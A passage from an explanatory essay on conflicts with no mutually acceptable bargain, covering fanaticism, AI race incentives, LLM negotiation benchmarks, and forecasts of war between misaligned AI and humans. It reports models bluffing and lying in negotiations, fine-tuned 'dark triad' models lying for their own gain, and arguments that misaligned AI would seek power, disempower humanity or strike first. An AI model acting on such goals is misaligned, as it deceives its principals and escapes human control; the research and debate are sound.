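Conflicts with no mutually acceptable bargain are most likely to involve groups whose aims have no limit. Fazal (2018), in *Religionist Rebels & the Sovereignty of the Divine*, uses the term "religionist rebels" for groups such as Islamic State that reject the system of sovereign states and justify themselves almost entirely by religion. They often refuse to negotiate with the states they challenge, and no border can satisfy them because they object to borders altogether. Fazal finds such rebels throughout the history of the state system, but they are a special category within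 religious conflict, which is itself only part of all conflict.

### From believers to governments

The share of individuals who refuse to trade is much larger than these groups' share of belligerents. In the surveys of sacred values, it ranged from about 14 per cent of Iranians asked about nuclear energy to roughly 80 per cent of refugees asked about the right of return, though the refugee survey covered only people who already opposed the compromise.

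Such percentages don't directly predict how principals behave. A government may bargain over something that most of its citizens hold sacred if it can survive their anger. It may also be unable to bargain over something that only a tenth of them hold sacred, if that tenth is armed or holds the balance of power in parliament. An AI system acting for a single believer would face that believer's full refusal, whereas one acting for a state would have to work with whatever position the state's politics produced.

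### The case that fanaticism drives the worst violence

The most ambitious attempt to measure the influence of uncompromising values is by Althaus and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. They define ideological fanaticism by three traits:

- absolute certainty about facts and morals;
- a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them";
- a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence.

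This definition is narrower than the philosophers' idea of a fanatic, which doesn't require hatred. All three traits come in degrees, and people are most dangerous when they have all of them. A Nazi who was open to evidence might change his mind. Martin Luther King Jr. had radical convictions, but he sought allies across racial lines and rejected violence.

Althaus and colleagues counted 116 episodes of mass killing since 1800 that each caused more than 100,000 deaths. Together they caused 266 million deaths, 68 per cent of them in the ten worst episodes. They judge that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of these ten, including the Taiping Rebellion in China, the Second World War, and the regimes of Stalin and Mao. The two exceptions are King Leopold's Congo, where the main motive was greed, and the First World War. In a wider count of episodes with more than 500,000 deaths, they attribute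 69 per cent of the deaths to fanatical actors and 16 per cent to non-fanatical ones.

They describe their classifications as uncertain. For instance, they split the Second World War into three entries, and adjusting for world population would probably bring in the Napoleonic Wars and reduce the eight to seven. Neither change would alter their general finding, since Stalin, Mao, the Taiping Rebellion and the Second World War together account for over 100 million deaths.

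They also surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and kept the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria. They asked whether people should create hell, if it doesn't exist, to punish the evil with extreme suffering forever. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14 per cent agreed and also said, in separate answers, that such suffering should last forever and that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19 to 25 per cent gave all three answers. These figures are not a reliable estimate of the share of people who would act on the idea, because the samples were not representative, many participants contradicted themselves, and the question was hypothetical, so answering it had no consequences.

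Someone who really wanted this would be spiteful in the sense used earlier, though one spiteful side is not enough to eliminate every bargain.

Althaus and colleagues argue that fanaticism worsens four of the five standard causes of war: overconfidence, sacred values, leaders whose interests diverge from their people's, and commitment problems. As an example of overconfidence, Islamic State took on a coalition backed by the United States on a budget of perhaps $2 billion. Fanatics' threats are also easier to believe than their promises, which makes treaties with them less useful. Of these effects, only sacred values and a population that welcomes war for its own sake can eliminate every mutually acceptable bargain. Fanaticism could therefore have caused much of the violence in the count even where such a bargain existed.

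### What the critics say

Some readers objected that the count was circular, because it included only intentional killing and then found that people with murderous ideologies were responsible. Althaus replied that killing can be intentional without being fanatical, as in the Congo. Including famines would add those in British India, which killed 25 to 30 million people, and the one caused by Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed around 30 million. The Atlantic and Arab slave trades each killed over 15 million people, but the count leaves out most of these deaths because they occurred before 1800.

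Another critic pointed to Genghis Khan, who built an empire by conquest and tolerated many religions. The critic argued that atrocities are really caused by imbalances of power, and that just as many people would have died without ideology. Althaus and colleagues mention evidence that Genghis believed heaven had granted him the right to rule the world. A conqueror's motive matters for bargaining because one who wants land and tribute wants things his victims can offer. Cities that submitted to the Mongols could often escape destruction, though on terrible terms.

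An Indonesian sociologist argued that mainstream ideologies can be as deadly as fanatical ones. Between 500,000 and 1 million people died in Indonesia's anti-communist massacres of 1965–66, which Western governments encouraged in the name of freedom. Althaus blamed fanatical anti-communism and said that liberal democracies had failed to live up to their principles. Other readers pointed out that Marxists defend communism in the same way. If any ideology counts as fanatical once its followers commit mass murder, then fanaticism is linked to mass murder by definition.

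The death count measures how much harm a movement did, so it is also limited as evidence of how often two parties capable of fighting had no terms they could both accept. Stalin's purges and Mao's Cultural Revolution fell largely on people who had no means of fighting back. A government that can kill its subjects with little risk to itself has no need to bargain with them, whatever its values.

Fanatical governments also compromise more than their rhetoric suggests. Althaus and colleagues name only three authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, which together have about 2 per cent of the world's people and 0.5 per cent of its output. The rulers of all three have made deals with the United States. North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium program in 1994, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in 2015, and the Taliban signed an agreement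 on the withdrawal of foreign troops in 2020. Both nuclear deals later collapsed, but each side had at some point preferred a limited agreement to the alternative.

### Why technology might make values matter more

Althaus and colleagues think that fanaticism will probably lose influence because fanatics find it hard to form coalitions and their dogmas lead them into blunders. But they estimate that 500 million to 1 billion people hold fanatical views, and they worry about what a few of them could do with advanced AI. The estimate is very rough and based largely on old surveys about support for violence.

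Until now, fanatics have needed a state's soldiers and officials to do harm on a vast scale. A small group that controlled an obedient superintelligent system might not need them. Less advanced technology has already spread beyond governments. Vision of Humanity counts 565 armed groups that carried out drone attacks between 2018 and 2025. AI could also help a regime watch its population, crush opposition and stay in power indefinitely. Making the system faithful to its principal would not prevent these harms if the principal intended them. Asking it to follow what the principal would want after reflection would not help either, since many fanatics would wish to become more devout rather than more open-minded.

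Althaus suggests that once technology has made everyone rich, few disputes will be about how to create jobs or make things affordable, and more will be about terminal values. This may well raise the proportion of conflicts that are hard to settle, but not necessarily their number, because abundance also makes it easy to satisfy anyone whose demands are limited.

### Leadership in AI as a prize

First place in AI is indivisible because only one company or country can hold it, but much of its value can be shared. The leader can sell access to its models, divide the revenue, admit inspectors or agree to a slower pace.

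Suppose A has a 0.6 chance of winning a race against B, and the race carries a 10 per cent risk of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If the prize is worth 1, A expects 0.54 from racing and B expects 0.36. They could instead agree that A will be first and will give B a share of whatever part of the prize can be divided. If that part is worth 0.5, A can give B anything from 0.36 to 0.46 and both do at least as well as by racing. If being first is worth more than 0.64, too little is left to satisfy B, and they need another issue to trade or an enforceable lottery to reach a deal.

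Companies seem easily able to settle such conflicts by sharing the gains, because they mostly want revenue and already own parts of one another. Google, which builds its own leading models, held about 14 per cent of its rival Anthropic in 2025, so it profits if Anthropic wins. A founder who wants to be remembered as the person who built the first superintelligence is harder to compensate for losing.

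Governments have spoken in more absolute terms. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Taken literally, this is a wish for supremacy, and two states that each wanted only that could reach no bargain acceptable to both. Days later China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed an international organization for cooperation on AI. His proposal is weak evidence that China would be willing to share if it were ahead, because the country that is behind has the most to gain from sharing.

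The United States was more flexible in practice than in its declarations. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips, which are used to train and run AI models, to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. The permission did not cover Nvidia's most advanced chips. The decision suggests that Washington would accept a smaller lead in exchange for money, as long as it stayed ahead. In early 2026 Althaus and colleagues favored tighter controls on such exports, partly to keep powerful AI away from fanatical and malevolent rulers. For anyone who shares that concern, the harm from an agreement depends on who the partner is, as it did for Britain in 1939. Althaus and colleagues add that trying to disempower fanatics whatever the consequences would itself risk conflict.

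The value of first place also depends on what happens to whoever comes second. A winner that could dominate everyone else could break any promise to compensate the loser once it had won, so the loser would have reason to reject such a promise. Shared ownership or inspection from the start might ease this commitment problem. But in January 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance that several powers would hold transformative AI at 74 per cent, up from around 50 per cent in 2024. If they are right, second place is worth a good deal, and the rivals are competing for something closer to a large share of power than total control.

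## What present AI systems show

Researchers have tested whether AI systems can recognize when no deal is possible, but nearly always in price negotiations. The experimenter sets the most a language model may pay or the least it may accept, and the model has nothing of its own at stake. These tests measure how well a model keeps to an assigned limit. They provide little evidence about what two systems would do if their terminal values were incompatible.

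### Walking away from a bad price

In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 AI agents haggle as buyers and sellers in a test called TERMS-Bench. Fixed random seeds gave every agent the same 1,800 episodes, with the same price limits and opponents. The buyer's maximum was above the seller's minimum in 1,200 episodes and below it in the other 600, where no price was acceptable to both. Nobody told the agents which kind of episode they were in. Their opponent was a simulator that followed written rules in six styles, from candid to adversarial, while a language model put its moves into words.

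| Agent | Agreed when a deal was possible | Agreed when none was possible | Episodes with a serious violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 97.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.8% | 0% | 0.06% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 99.9% | 0% | 0.06% |
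| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.5% | 0% | 0.61% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0% | 1.33% |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 0% | 1.50% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 98.2% | 0.17% | 2.06% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0% | 0% |

Twelve of the 13 models never made a deal they should have refused, and Qwen3.6-Plus made one in 600 episodes. In a second version built on Amazon price histories, none of the 11 models tested made such a deal.

This record looks somewhat better than it is because the simulator never goes beyond its own limit. Suppose a buyer may pay at most $90 and the seller needs at least $110. If the buyer's agent offers $100, it breaks its instructions, but the simulator, playing the seller, rejects the offer and the episode ends without a deal. A seller as careless as the buyer might have accepted, leaving both worse off than with no deal. The last column of the table counts such lapses together with other invalid moves,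 which Qwen3.6-Plus made in about 37 episodes.

An agent can avoid a bad deal without realizing that no good one exists. Zhang and colleagues found that agents varied in how often they identified the impasse and rejected the deal outright. GPT-4o-mini accepted no bad deals, but this is weak evidence that it recognized impasses, since it also missed almost half of the good deals.

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues had language models negotiate with each other rather than with a simulator. Five models from 2025 played every pairing in both roles, for 15,000 negotiations. In 5,000 of these, no deal was possible within both sides' limits. The researchers instructed each model to calculate its gain or loss before accepting an offer. In the impossible cases, buyers almost never broke their limits. Sellers did so more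 often, at rates from zero for OpenAI's o3 to 2.3 per cent for GPT-4.1.

These averages hide how much the results depended on the opponent. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 23 of 200 impossible cases (11.5 per cent) and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 19 of 200 (9.5 per cent). Neither model sold at a loss to any of the other four buyers, which bargained less hard than o3.

Bergemann and colleagues also showed how training can create this kind of weakness. They first trained two small Qwen models to imitate another model's negotiations, then rewarded them for good results against GPT-4.1. When no good deal was possible, the smaller model sold at a loss in 4 per cent of cases before the imitation stage and in 0.5 per cent or less after it. After the reward stage, the rate was back to 4 per cent against GPT-4.1 and was 6.5 per cent against o3-mini, which the model had not met in training.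 The researchers attribute this to the reward, which gave nothing for the outcome either when a model correctly walked away or when it sold at a loss. A model that was unsure whether a good deal existed therefore could not lower its reward by accepting. The larger model, trained with the same reward, never exceeded 0.25 per cent.

### A site whose use is not for sale

The scenario closest to a conflict of values in these tests is Site Purchase, which Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) used in *PieArena* to screen models for a larger negotiation benchmark. A buyer and a seller negotiate over a piece of land, and their price limits overlap. But the buyer insists on complete freedom to change how the land is used, while the seller will sell only if its present use continues. The seller gives that use lexical priority over money, as both faiths did with the shrine. The correct response is to recognize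 that these demands are incompatible and leave without a deal.

Zhu and colleagues had each of 232 models negotiate with a copy of itself six times, in a setting where no deal should have been possible. More than a third of the models (83) made at least one deal anyway, and the other 149 never did.

This looks far worse than the results on price, but the test was also stricter, since a model failed if it made a deal in even one of its six runs. If every model had made a deal in about 7 per cent of its runs, about as many would have failed. The pool also included many weaker models. Passing was also weak evidence of understanding. Only 20 of the 149 went on to complete all six negotiations over a job offer where good deals existed, so some of those that walked away from the site may have been poor at agreeing on anything.

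Other results from PieArena also suggest that models keep to their limits less reliably when they negotiate over more than price. When haggling over a single price, GPT-4.1 never accepted a deal worth less to it than walking away. In negotiations over several issues, it met that standard 96.8 per cent of the time. ERNIE-4.5 met it 99.1 per cent of the time when negotiating a single price and 93.0 per cent when negotiating several issues.

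Zhu and colleagues designed the Site Purchase scenario partly to catch models that treat money as compensation for something their side has declared not for sale. Human absolutists responded to such offers with anger. A model may instead take the money because the sacred value came from a paragraph of instructions and competes with a trained habit of being agreeable. The scenario shows whether models can represent someone else's sacred value, but not what they would do with one of their own.

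### What a bad agreement conceals

When an agent agrees to terms its principal would reject, there is still no bargain that both principals would accept. In an earlier example, A wanted at least 0.60 of a prize and B would concede no more than 0.56, because each counted agreeing as a loss of 0.12. Suppose A's agent signs for 0.56 anyway. The agreement is worth 0.56 − 0.12 = 0.44 to A, less than the 0.48 it expected from fighting. If A can repudiate the agreement, the conflict returns, perhaps after B has acted on the deal. Otherwise, A is left with a loss it would never have accepted.

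The mistake can also be harder to spot when the conflict is over values. A seller who gets $90 for something worth $110 can see the loss on the invoice. In Site Purchase, two agents could agree that the buyer will "respect the character of the site", and each principal could think they had won until work on the site began.

Agents that agree too readily would also distort the evidence about how common such conflicts are. An agreement between two AI agents shows that their principals had an acceptable bargain only if both agents reliably refuse bad terms. A high rate of agreement could therefore mean that few principals have incompatible values, or that their agents are accepting terms that violate those values. Conversely, an agent like GPT-4o-mini, which turned down many good deals, would make solvable disputes look insoluble.

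### Whether models have preferences that could clash

If AI systems had no preferences of their own, every conflict between them would be a conflict between their principals. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested for such preferences in five frontier models from two providers, which they did not name. They asked each model which it preferred in all 2,556 pairings of 72 potential donation recipients. Separately, each model ranked 36 of the recipients in a single list. The two orderings matched closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order.

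When a simulated user asked which of two entities to give to, the models' recommendations closely followed their own preference rankings (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98), though nobody had told them to act on their preferences. The models also refused more often to give advice about entities they ranked lower (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83).

These preferences had much less effect on how hard the models worked. Slama and colleagues gave the models reading questions and said that correct answers would win money for one of the entities. Two models were more accurate when a favored entity stood to gain, but by less than one percentage point. One model showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no relationship. On longer tasks in which the models acted as agents, the researchers found no effect. *Value Leakage* (2026), however, reports that how long models persisted in an agentic task that led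 to a donation depended on who would receive it. Whether present models work harder for causes they favor is therefore unsettled.

Other studies also find orderly preferences without a firm link to behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a utility ranking to the choices of seven models, then used it to predict choices left out of the fit. The predictions were right 94.4 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 92.1 per cent for policy outcomes to 98.6 per cent for religious ones. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared what models chose in one-off questions about sharing with what they chose in strategic games. The models appeared more generous in the questions, where they gave more weight to the partner's payoff. Concern about the gap between the two payoffs explained little in either setting,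 so the study found no sign that the models wanted to come out ahead for its own sake.

A consistent ranking doesn't rule out a bargain. Two models that rank a pair of charities in opposite orders can divide a donation between them. When Slama and colleagues asked models how to distribute $100,000 among 36 entities, the models gave more to the entities they preferred (correlations of 0.80 to 0.91). An agent that cared only about its favorite would have given it everything. The request to distribute the money may have encouraged the models to spread it, but their answers look more like the result of many modest preferences than of a single overriding one. To find a value that could rule out every acceptable bargain, researchers would have to offer a model more and more of everything else and see whether it ever compromised on that value.

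### Antisocial traits from a few dozen examples

Preferences hostile to others would be more dangerous, and developers can instill something resembling them with very little training. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained models to give the most extreme answers to standard questionnaires for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, three personality traits that psychologists group together. The training set for Machiavellianism had only 36 items, and all three sets together had about 140. The researchers made 56 variants from seven base models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, with half trained towards the traits and half away from them.

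The researchers then gave the variants different tests, including moral dilemmas in which the harmful act is wrong both by its consequences and by ordinary moral rules. The original models endorsed the harmful act 22.3 per cent of the time, those trained on all three sets 44.3 per cent, and the Machiavellian ones 54.0 per cent. Lies that benefited the model at another's expense rose from about a third of opportunities to nearly half.

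One questionnaire scale comes close to measuring spite, because it covers reactions such as joy at other people's pain. Lower scores mean more of these reactions. The average fell from 4.64 out of 5 in the original models to 2.39 in the Machiavellian ones. The kind of training accounted for 45 per cent of the variation on this scale, 39 per cent on the dilemmas and 68 per cent on a separate Machiavellianism test, but only 5 per cent of the variation in whether models told the truth when doing so helped someone else.

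These are large effects from tiny amounts of data, but a model trained on questionnaires may have learned mainly how a nasty person answers them. The variants also differed widely. Among the Machiavellian ones, the standard deviation on the dilemmas was 26.5 percentage points, so some barely changed. The base models were fairly old, and the experiments did not include bargaining.

A simple bargaining test of spite would offer an AI system the chance to pay $1 to take $2 away from a rival, with nothing to gain from it later. In the earlier model of spite, an agent accepts only if its weight on the rival's gain is above 0.5. Varying the $2 would measure the weight more precisely, and testing pairs of agents would show whether the product of their weights ever reaches 1, where the zone of agreement closes. Lulla and colleagues produced these traits deliberately, so their experiment is more relevant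 to a malicious principal with access to a model's training than to an ordinary developer.

### Rules that no offer can change

Developers also give models absolute rules on purpose. Anthropic, for example, includes hard constraints in the constitution it publishes for its Claude models. Zhu and colleagues represent such a rule as a deal-breaker with a utility of minus infinity, which no gain can offset. In this respect the rule works like lexical priority.

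A rule that covers only what the model itself does leaves more room for bargaining than a goal that outranks everything else. A system that must never help anyone build a biological weapon has to reject any agreement that requires such help, but it can bargain normally about all other matters. A system that ranks preventing such weapons above everything else would sacrifice any treaty, and any amount of money or freedom, to make an attack slightly less likely, so every negotiation with it would turn on how the outcome affects that risk.

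A rule of the first kind empties the zone of agreement only if every deal in the zone would require the forbidden act. Suppose A and B would both accept any share for A between 0.48 and 0.68. If a rule forbids A's agent from signing for less than 0.60, deals from 0.60 to 0.68 remain possible, but if the minimum were 0.70, no deal would be possible.

A developer has good reason to want a model that nobody can bargain out of such a rule. If a model weighed the benefits of helping with a weapon against the dangers, people could easily invent benefits to persuade it. GPT-4.1's sales to o3 show that a persistent opponent can persuade a model to break even a simple numerical limit in its instructions. An absolute rule also gives others less reason to make threats, provided they believe the model will follow it. However, the model will also refuse in the rare case where an exception would have saved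 lives.

AI models often bluff when they negotiate. In PieArena, OpenAI's o4-mini-high had a lie rate of 6.4 per cent in negotiations over several issues and 46.8 per cent in negotiations over price alone, according to another model that judged the transcripts. An agent's claim that it cannot accept a term is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse. A rule that its developer published before the talks began is harder to dismiss as a tactic, although outsiders still have to trust that training made the model obey it.

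Two systems whose rules only forbid actions can always obey them at the same time by doing nothing. But rules that require results can be impossible to satisfy together, as when one system must keep a site as it is and another must be free to rebuild it. How much this matters depends on the disagreement outcome, which is what happens if they reach no deal. In Site Purchase, the seller then keeps the land and the buyer looks elsewhere. The stakes would be higher if both already occupied the land and would fight over it without a deal.

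Developers' rules for AI agents can also block a deal that two companies both want. If the only terms acceptable to both companies involve something their agents are forbidden to do, the agents will report an impasse that neither company's terminal values caused. The companies can still sign the deal themselves, unless they have handed over so much of their business to the agents that they can no longer carry out the deal without them.

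## How common such conflicts would be among advanced AI systems

Nobody has observed two AI systems with terminal values of their own bargaining over high stakes, so forecasts of how often they would find no acceptable bargain rest on argument. These forecasts depend heavily on where the systems' goals would come from. Most forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human workers across much of the economy.

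### Why they might be rare

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) call a conflict costly if some other outcome would have been better for every agent involved. They argue that, setting aside a few cases they consider implausible, agents that maximize expected utility end up in costly conflict for only three reasons. Two are private information and the inability to commit, as in Fearon's account. The third is miscoordination, in which each side commits to a demand without knowing what the other will commit to, and the demands turn out to be incompatible.

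In all three cases, there is a bargain that both sides would prefer to conflict. Such a bargain can be absent only if conflict is not costly in this sense. Clifton and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. A purely spiteful agent acts as if its only aim were to minimize another agent's utility. An unforgiving agent would rather punish the other side indefinitely than accept anything but its preferred settlement.

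One purely spiteful agent is enough to prevent a bargain. With p at 0.6 and d at 0.2, B expects 0.32 from a fight, so it rejects any deal that gives it less, while a purely spiteful A rejects any deal that gives B more. An unforgiving agent can still make a deal with a partner willing to meet its demand. But if one unforgiving agent insists on 0.7 of the prize and another on 0.5, no division can satisfy both.

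Clifton and colleagues call both cases "prima facie quite unlikely" because they are the extremes of a spectrum, though they don't estimate a probability. They also describe these as cases where conflict costs one agent nothing, but that alone wouldn't rule out a bargain. In Fearon's version of the model, if fighting costs A nothing and costs B 0.2, both sides still accept any share for A from 0.6 to 0.8, and A prefers any share above 0.6 to fighting.

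Their judgment covers only part of the problem. The analysis leaves out agents that give a shrine lexical priority, because no single numerical scale can represent a good that outranks everything else, so these agents don't maximize expected utility in the ordinary sense. The analysis could include an agent that counts agreeing as a moral loss, but such an agent is neither purely spiteful nor unforgiving.

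The claim that such conflicts would be rare also assumes that training seldom produces extreme goals. Clifton and colleagues think training could well produce milder ones. It might do so by rewarding agents for beating their opponents. A system might also learn its preferences from human behavior without correcting for human biases, and so become more belligerent than the people it learned from would want.

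These milder preferences are dangerous because they leave less room for error. If neither A nor B cares how the other fares, they can still find a bargain when each overestimates its own chance of winning by up to 12 percentage points. If each puts a spite weight of 0.5 on the other's gain, that margin falls to about 4 points, and at a weight of 0.9 it is less than 1 point. A war between two mildly spiteful systems would then seem to result from poor information, even though their values had made it far more likely.

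### Whether misaligned AI would settle with humans

A misaligned AI system has goals that its developers didn't intend. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Leong (2024) shared a paper by Leonard Dung, who argues that such systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Matthew Barnett, who now works at the AI startup Mechanize, replied that misaligned systems would be more likely to negotiate.

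Barnett relies on the economic theory of war, in which the losses from fighting give well-informed parties a reason to settle, whatever their values. Large countries leave many weaker ones alone, which he attributes to the losses conquest would bring rather than to shared values. He finds that most people expect genetically engineered humans to trade with ordinary ones, even if the engineered humans became much smarter, and he sees no reason to expect otherwise of AI.

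Barnett thinks a war between humans and AI is plausible, with a probability above 10 per cent, but not the default outcome. He also doubts that the two sides would divide neatly into humans and machines. Elsewhere he has estimated a chance of around 5 per cent that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction, assuming transformative AI arrives this century.

Dung and Barnett disagree about how training forms goals. Dung thinks that reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward, often produces agents that pursue a single goal. Such an agent, if powerful, unified and unconcerned with people, would plausibly try to take control. Barnett replies that reinforcement learning only selects models that score well, so their goals could be as messy as ours. He also expects systems trained on human data to share some values with us, as strangers do with each other.

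In the same discussion, Wei Dai objected that people have no experience of fighting AI and could badly misjudge their chances. Suppose the AI side puts its chance of winning at 99 per cent and humans put theirs at 50 per cent. These estimates add up to 149 per cent, so a bargain exists only if both sides expect a war to destroy at least about a third of what they are fighting over. Barnett answered that humans already misjudge their wars with each other, yet are at peace most of the time.

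Wei Dai thought distrust was an even more likely cause of war. Humans who made peace could not know whether a more powerful AI would dispossess them later. The humans would also consume much and produce little, and societies have often turned against such groups, as communist governments did against landlords.

These objections concern information and trust, and both sides in the debate mostly assume that some bargain exists. Barnett points out that economic models allow for agents whose goals don't overlap at all. But the losses from war give such agents, like the paperclip and staple makers, a reason to settle that a purely spiteful agent lacks.

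Even a bargain that both sides prefer to war can be grim for humans. If AI would win a war with probability 0.99 and the war would destroy a hundredth of the world's resources, both sides prefer any deal that gives humans between about 1 and 2 per cent. Barnett regards a future in which humans get less than 1 per cent of world income as acceptable if they live well, which they might in a vastly richer world. But if humans at first need 5 per cent of existing resources to survive, no division that the AI would accept keeps them alive. Both sides would do better with a lottery that gives humans their 5 per cent with probability 0.3 than with a war that humans have a 0.01 chance of winning. If humans lost the lottery, however, they would do better to fight than to accept the result.

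### Whether unlimited goals will spread

MacAskill and Moorhouse, in an essay for Forethought, give reasons to expect linear goals to become more common. They suppose that advanced AI makes the people who decide how society develops millions or even billions of times richer. At that level of wealth, most people would soon satisfy their wants for themselves and spend any further resources on whatever they still want more of. People who care about the distant future as much as the present would also tend to save more, and might come to own a growing share of all wealth. Long reflection with the help of superintelligent advisers might also lead more people to adopt linear, non-discounting views.

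None of this requires people to become more altruistic. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth without reducing it, but give away only about $50 billion, or 6 per cent of that. Someone could have an unlimited desire for copies of themselves, for shrines to their own image, or for more galaxy-sized works of art than their rival has. The last is the most dangerous for bargaining because it is a desire for supremacy.

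Any estimate of how many people would have linear preferences is a guess. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that if one person in N has altruistic preferences, altruists will make up roughly 10 in N of those with linear preferences of any kind. If all altruists have linear preferences, this implies that about a tenth of all people would have them.

People might reach an agreement about distant galaxies more easily before they become rich than afterwards. Once rich, they resemble the satiable agent whose 1 per cent was already safe, because only their mild, unlimited wants are left to bargain over.

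MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect moral views to diverge. They compare people today to walkers who set out from the same place in different directions and are still close together after ten metres. After 100 miles, even a small difference in direction would leave them far apart. Some present agreement comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People who no longer need their neighbors' approval or trade might not adapt in this way.

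Superintelligent advisers might correct the factual mistakes and bad reasoning that cause many moral disagreements. But two people who came to believe in maximizing pleasure could still disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind should have them. If there are objective moral truths, people might learn them and still not care to act on them. If there are none, MacAskill and Moorhouse see little reason to expect people who start from different intuitions to reach the same moral views.

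This forecast is mainly about people, and it carries over to AI systems that faithfully serve them. A system whose goals arose by accident in training could have linear or satiable goals for unrelated reasons. Linear and divergent goals would leave less to gain from trade, but the parties would still gain by avoiding a destructive war. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, we should expect narrow bargaining zones to be more common, and empty ones to occur mostly where people want to outdo each other or can't tolerate each other's projects.

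Althaus suggests that abundance will leave mainly disputes about terminal values. This assumes that many of today's disputes are about means, that wealth and knowledge will settle these, and that the people whom AI systems serve will still differ over ends. Suppose that 90 of 100 disputes are about means and 10 are about ends. If abundance settles 80 of the disputes about means, the share about ends rises from a tenth to a half, but their number stays at 10. That number grows only if new disputes about ends appear, for instance over the treatment of digital minds.

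### What greater capability would change

More capable systems could solve problems of trust and information that people cannot. Clifton and colleagues suggest that two AI systems could let copies of themselves inspect each other and send back only what the originals need to reach a deal. A system could then prove how strong it is without revealing a secret weapon. Two systems could also build a successor designed to carry out their treaty. Forethought expects superintelligence to make "iron-clad contracts" possible.

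| Why no bargain exists, or why the parties can't use it | What better verification and enforcement could do | What they would leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| The stake is indivisible | Make lotteries and turn-taking safe to accept | Any objection to drawing lots |
| Both sides give the same thing lexical priority | Help both agree on the odds, so that they can find the one draw acceptable to both | The ranking, and any ban on drawing lots |
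| Agreeing is a moral loss | Nothing directly | The loss |
| The product of the spite weights is 1 or more | Nothing | The opposed wants |
| Both goals are linear and war is cheap | Help both agree on the odds | The narrow range |
| Keeping the peace costs more than fighting | Let both sides disarm | Little |

Capable systems could also help indirectly. Forethought imagines enormous numbers of AI delegates searching for deals that people would never notice. The delegates might find another issue valuable enough to outweigh a moral objection to a deal, as the port did in the earlier example.

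Better reasoning can change a value that rests on a mistake. A person who considers a site sacred because of a false belief about its history might stop doing so after correcting that belief. But an agent can reason flawlessly about how to frustrate a rival or protect a shrine without coming to want something else. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Miller and colleagues identify an exception in agents that rewrite their goals to bargain better.

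Some advances could make settlement harder. More precise weapons, for example, would make conflict less destructive, so a side with a moral objection to agreeing would have less reason to settle anyway. Clifton and colleagues warn that making agents modestly more credible could also backfire, because agents may make more threats when their threats are easier to believe.

Early AGI systems might also be able to start a devastating war before they gained the abilities that could help prevent one, such as inspecting one another or designing a trustworthy successor. A system that paused to make itself more transparent could fall behind its rivals. Even much later, two vast AI civilizations might be too complex for either to verify what the other would do. And verification cannot prevent every conflict between agents that must commit themselves before they know what others have committed to. Clifton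 and colleagues suggest that such agents could agree in advance to bargain a second time if their first demands are incompatible, and a third time if the second attempt fails.

### Conflicts between AI systems and their principals

An AI system might also come into conflict with the people it is supposed to serve. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model of war to this case, an approach partly inspired by an exchange between Barnett and Wei Dai. He considers AI systems that are about as powerful as humanity, reason strategically and have goals that conflict with humanity's. He expects the goals to conflict because training shapes a system's goals only indirectly, and because almost any goal gives a system a reason to seek power and resources.

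Goldstein argues that the danger comes from problems of information and commitment. Scores on tests of AI ability don't translate into odds of winning a war, and there has never been a war between humans and AI systems. Biological weapons, for example, might have no effect on machines. Some people may refuse to believe that an AI system could be a real opponent, and so put their own chance of victory at 100 per cent.

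The balance of power would also keep changing. If AI systems are growing stronger, humans have reason to fear that any deal made today will be replaced by a worse one later, and so have reason to attack first. The systems may anticipate this and strike before humans do. Goldstein adds that the two sides may struggle to limit a war once it begins. Human enemies have used coastlines and the ban on nuclear weapons as limits, but an AI system may have no cities or territory that humans could agree to spare in return for it sparing theirs. In his example, each side receives a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war, yet a side that expects the other to wage total war does best to wage it too.

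Goldstein's remedies include measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth, granting AI systems territory and letting them take part in democratic politics. He wants institutions that would give AI systems reasons to cooperate whatever their goals. This is sensible if their goals leave room for a bargain, as linear goals do, but better institutions couldn't satisfy a system whose only goal was to thwart humanity. The model also doesn't apply when one side is overwhelmingly stronger. Goldstein compares that case to people stepping on anthills, where the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting.

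### The off-switch and self-improvement

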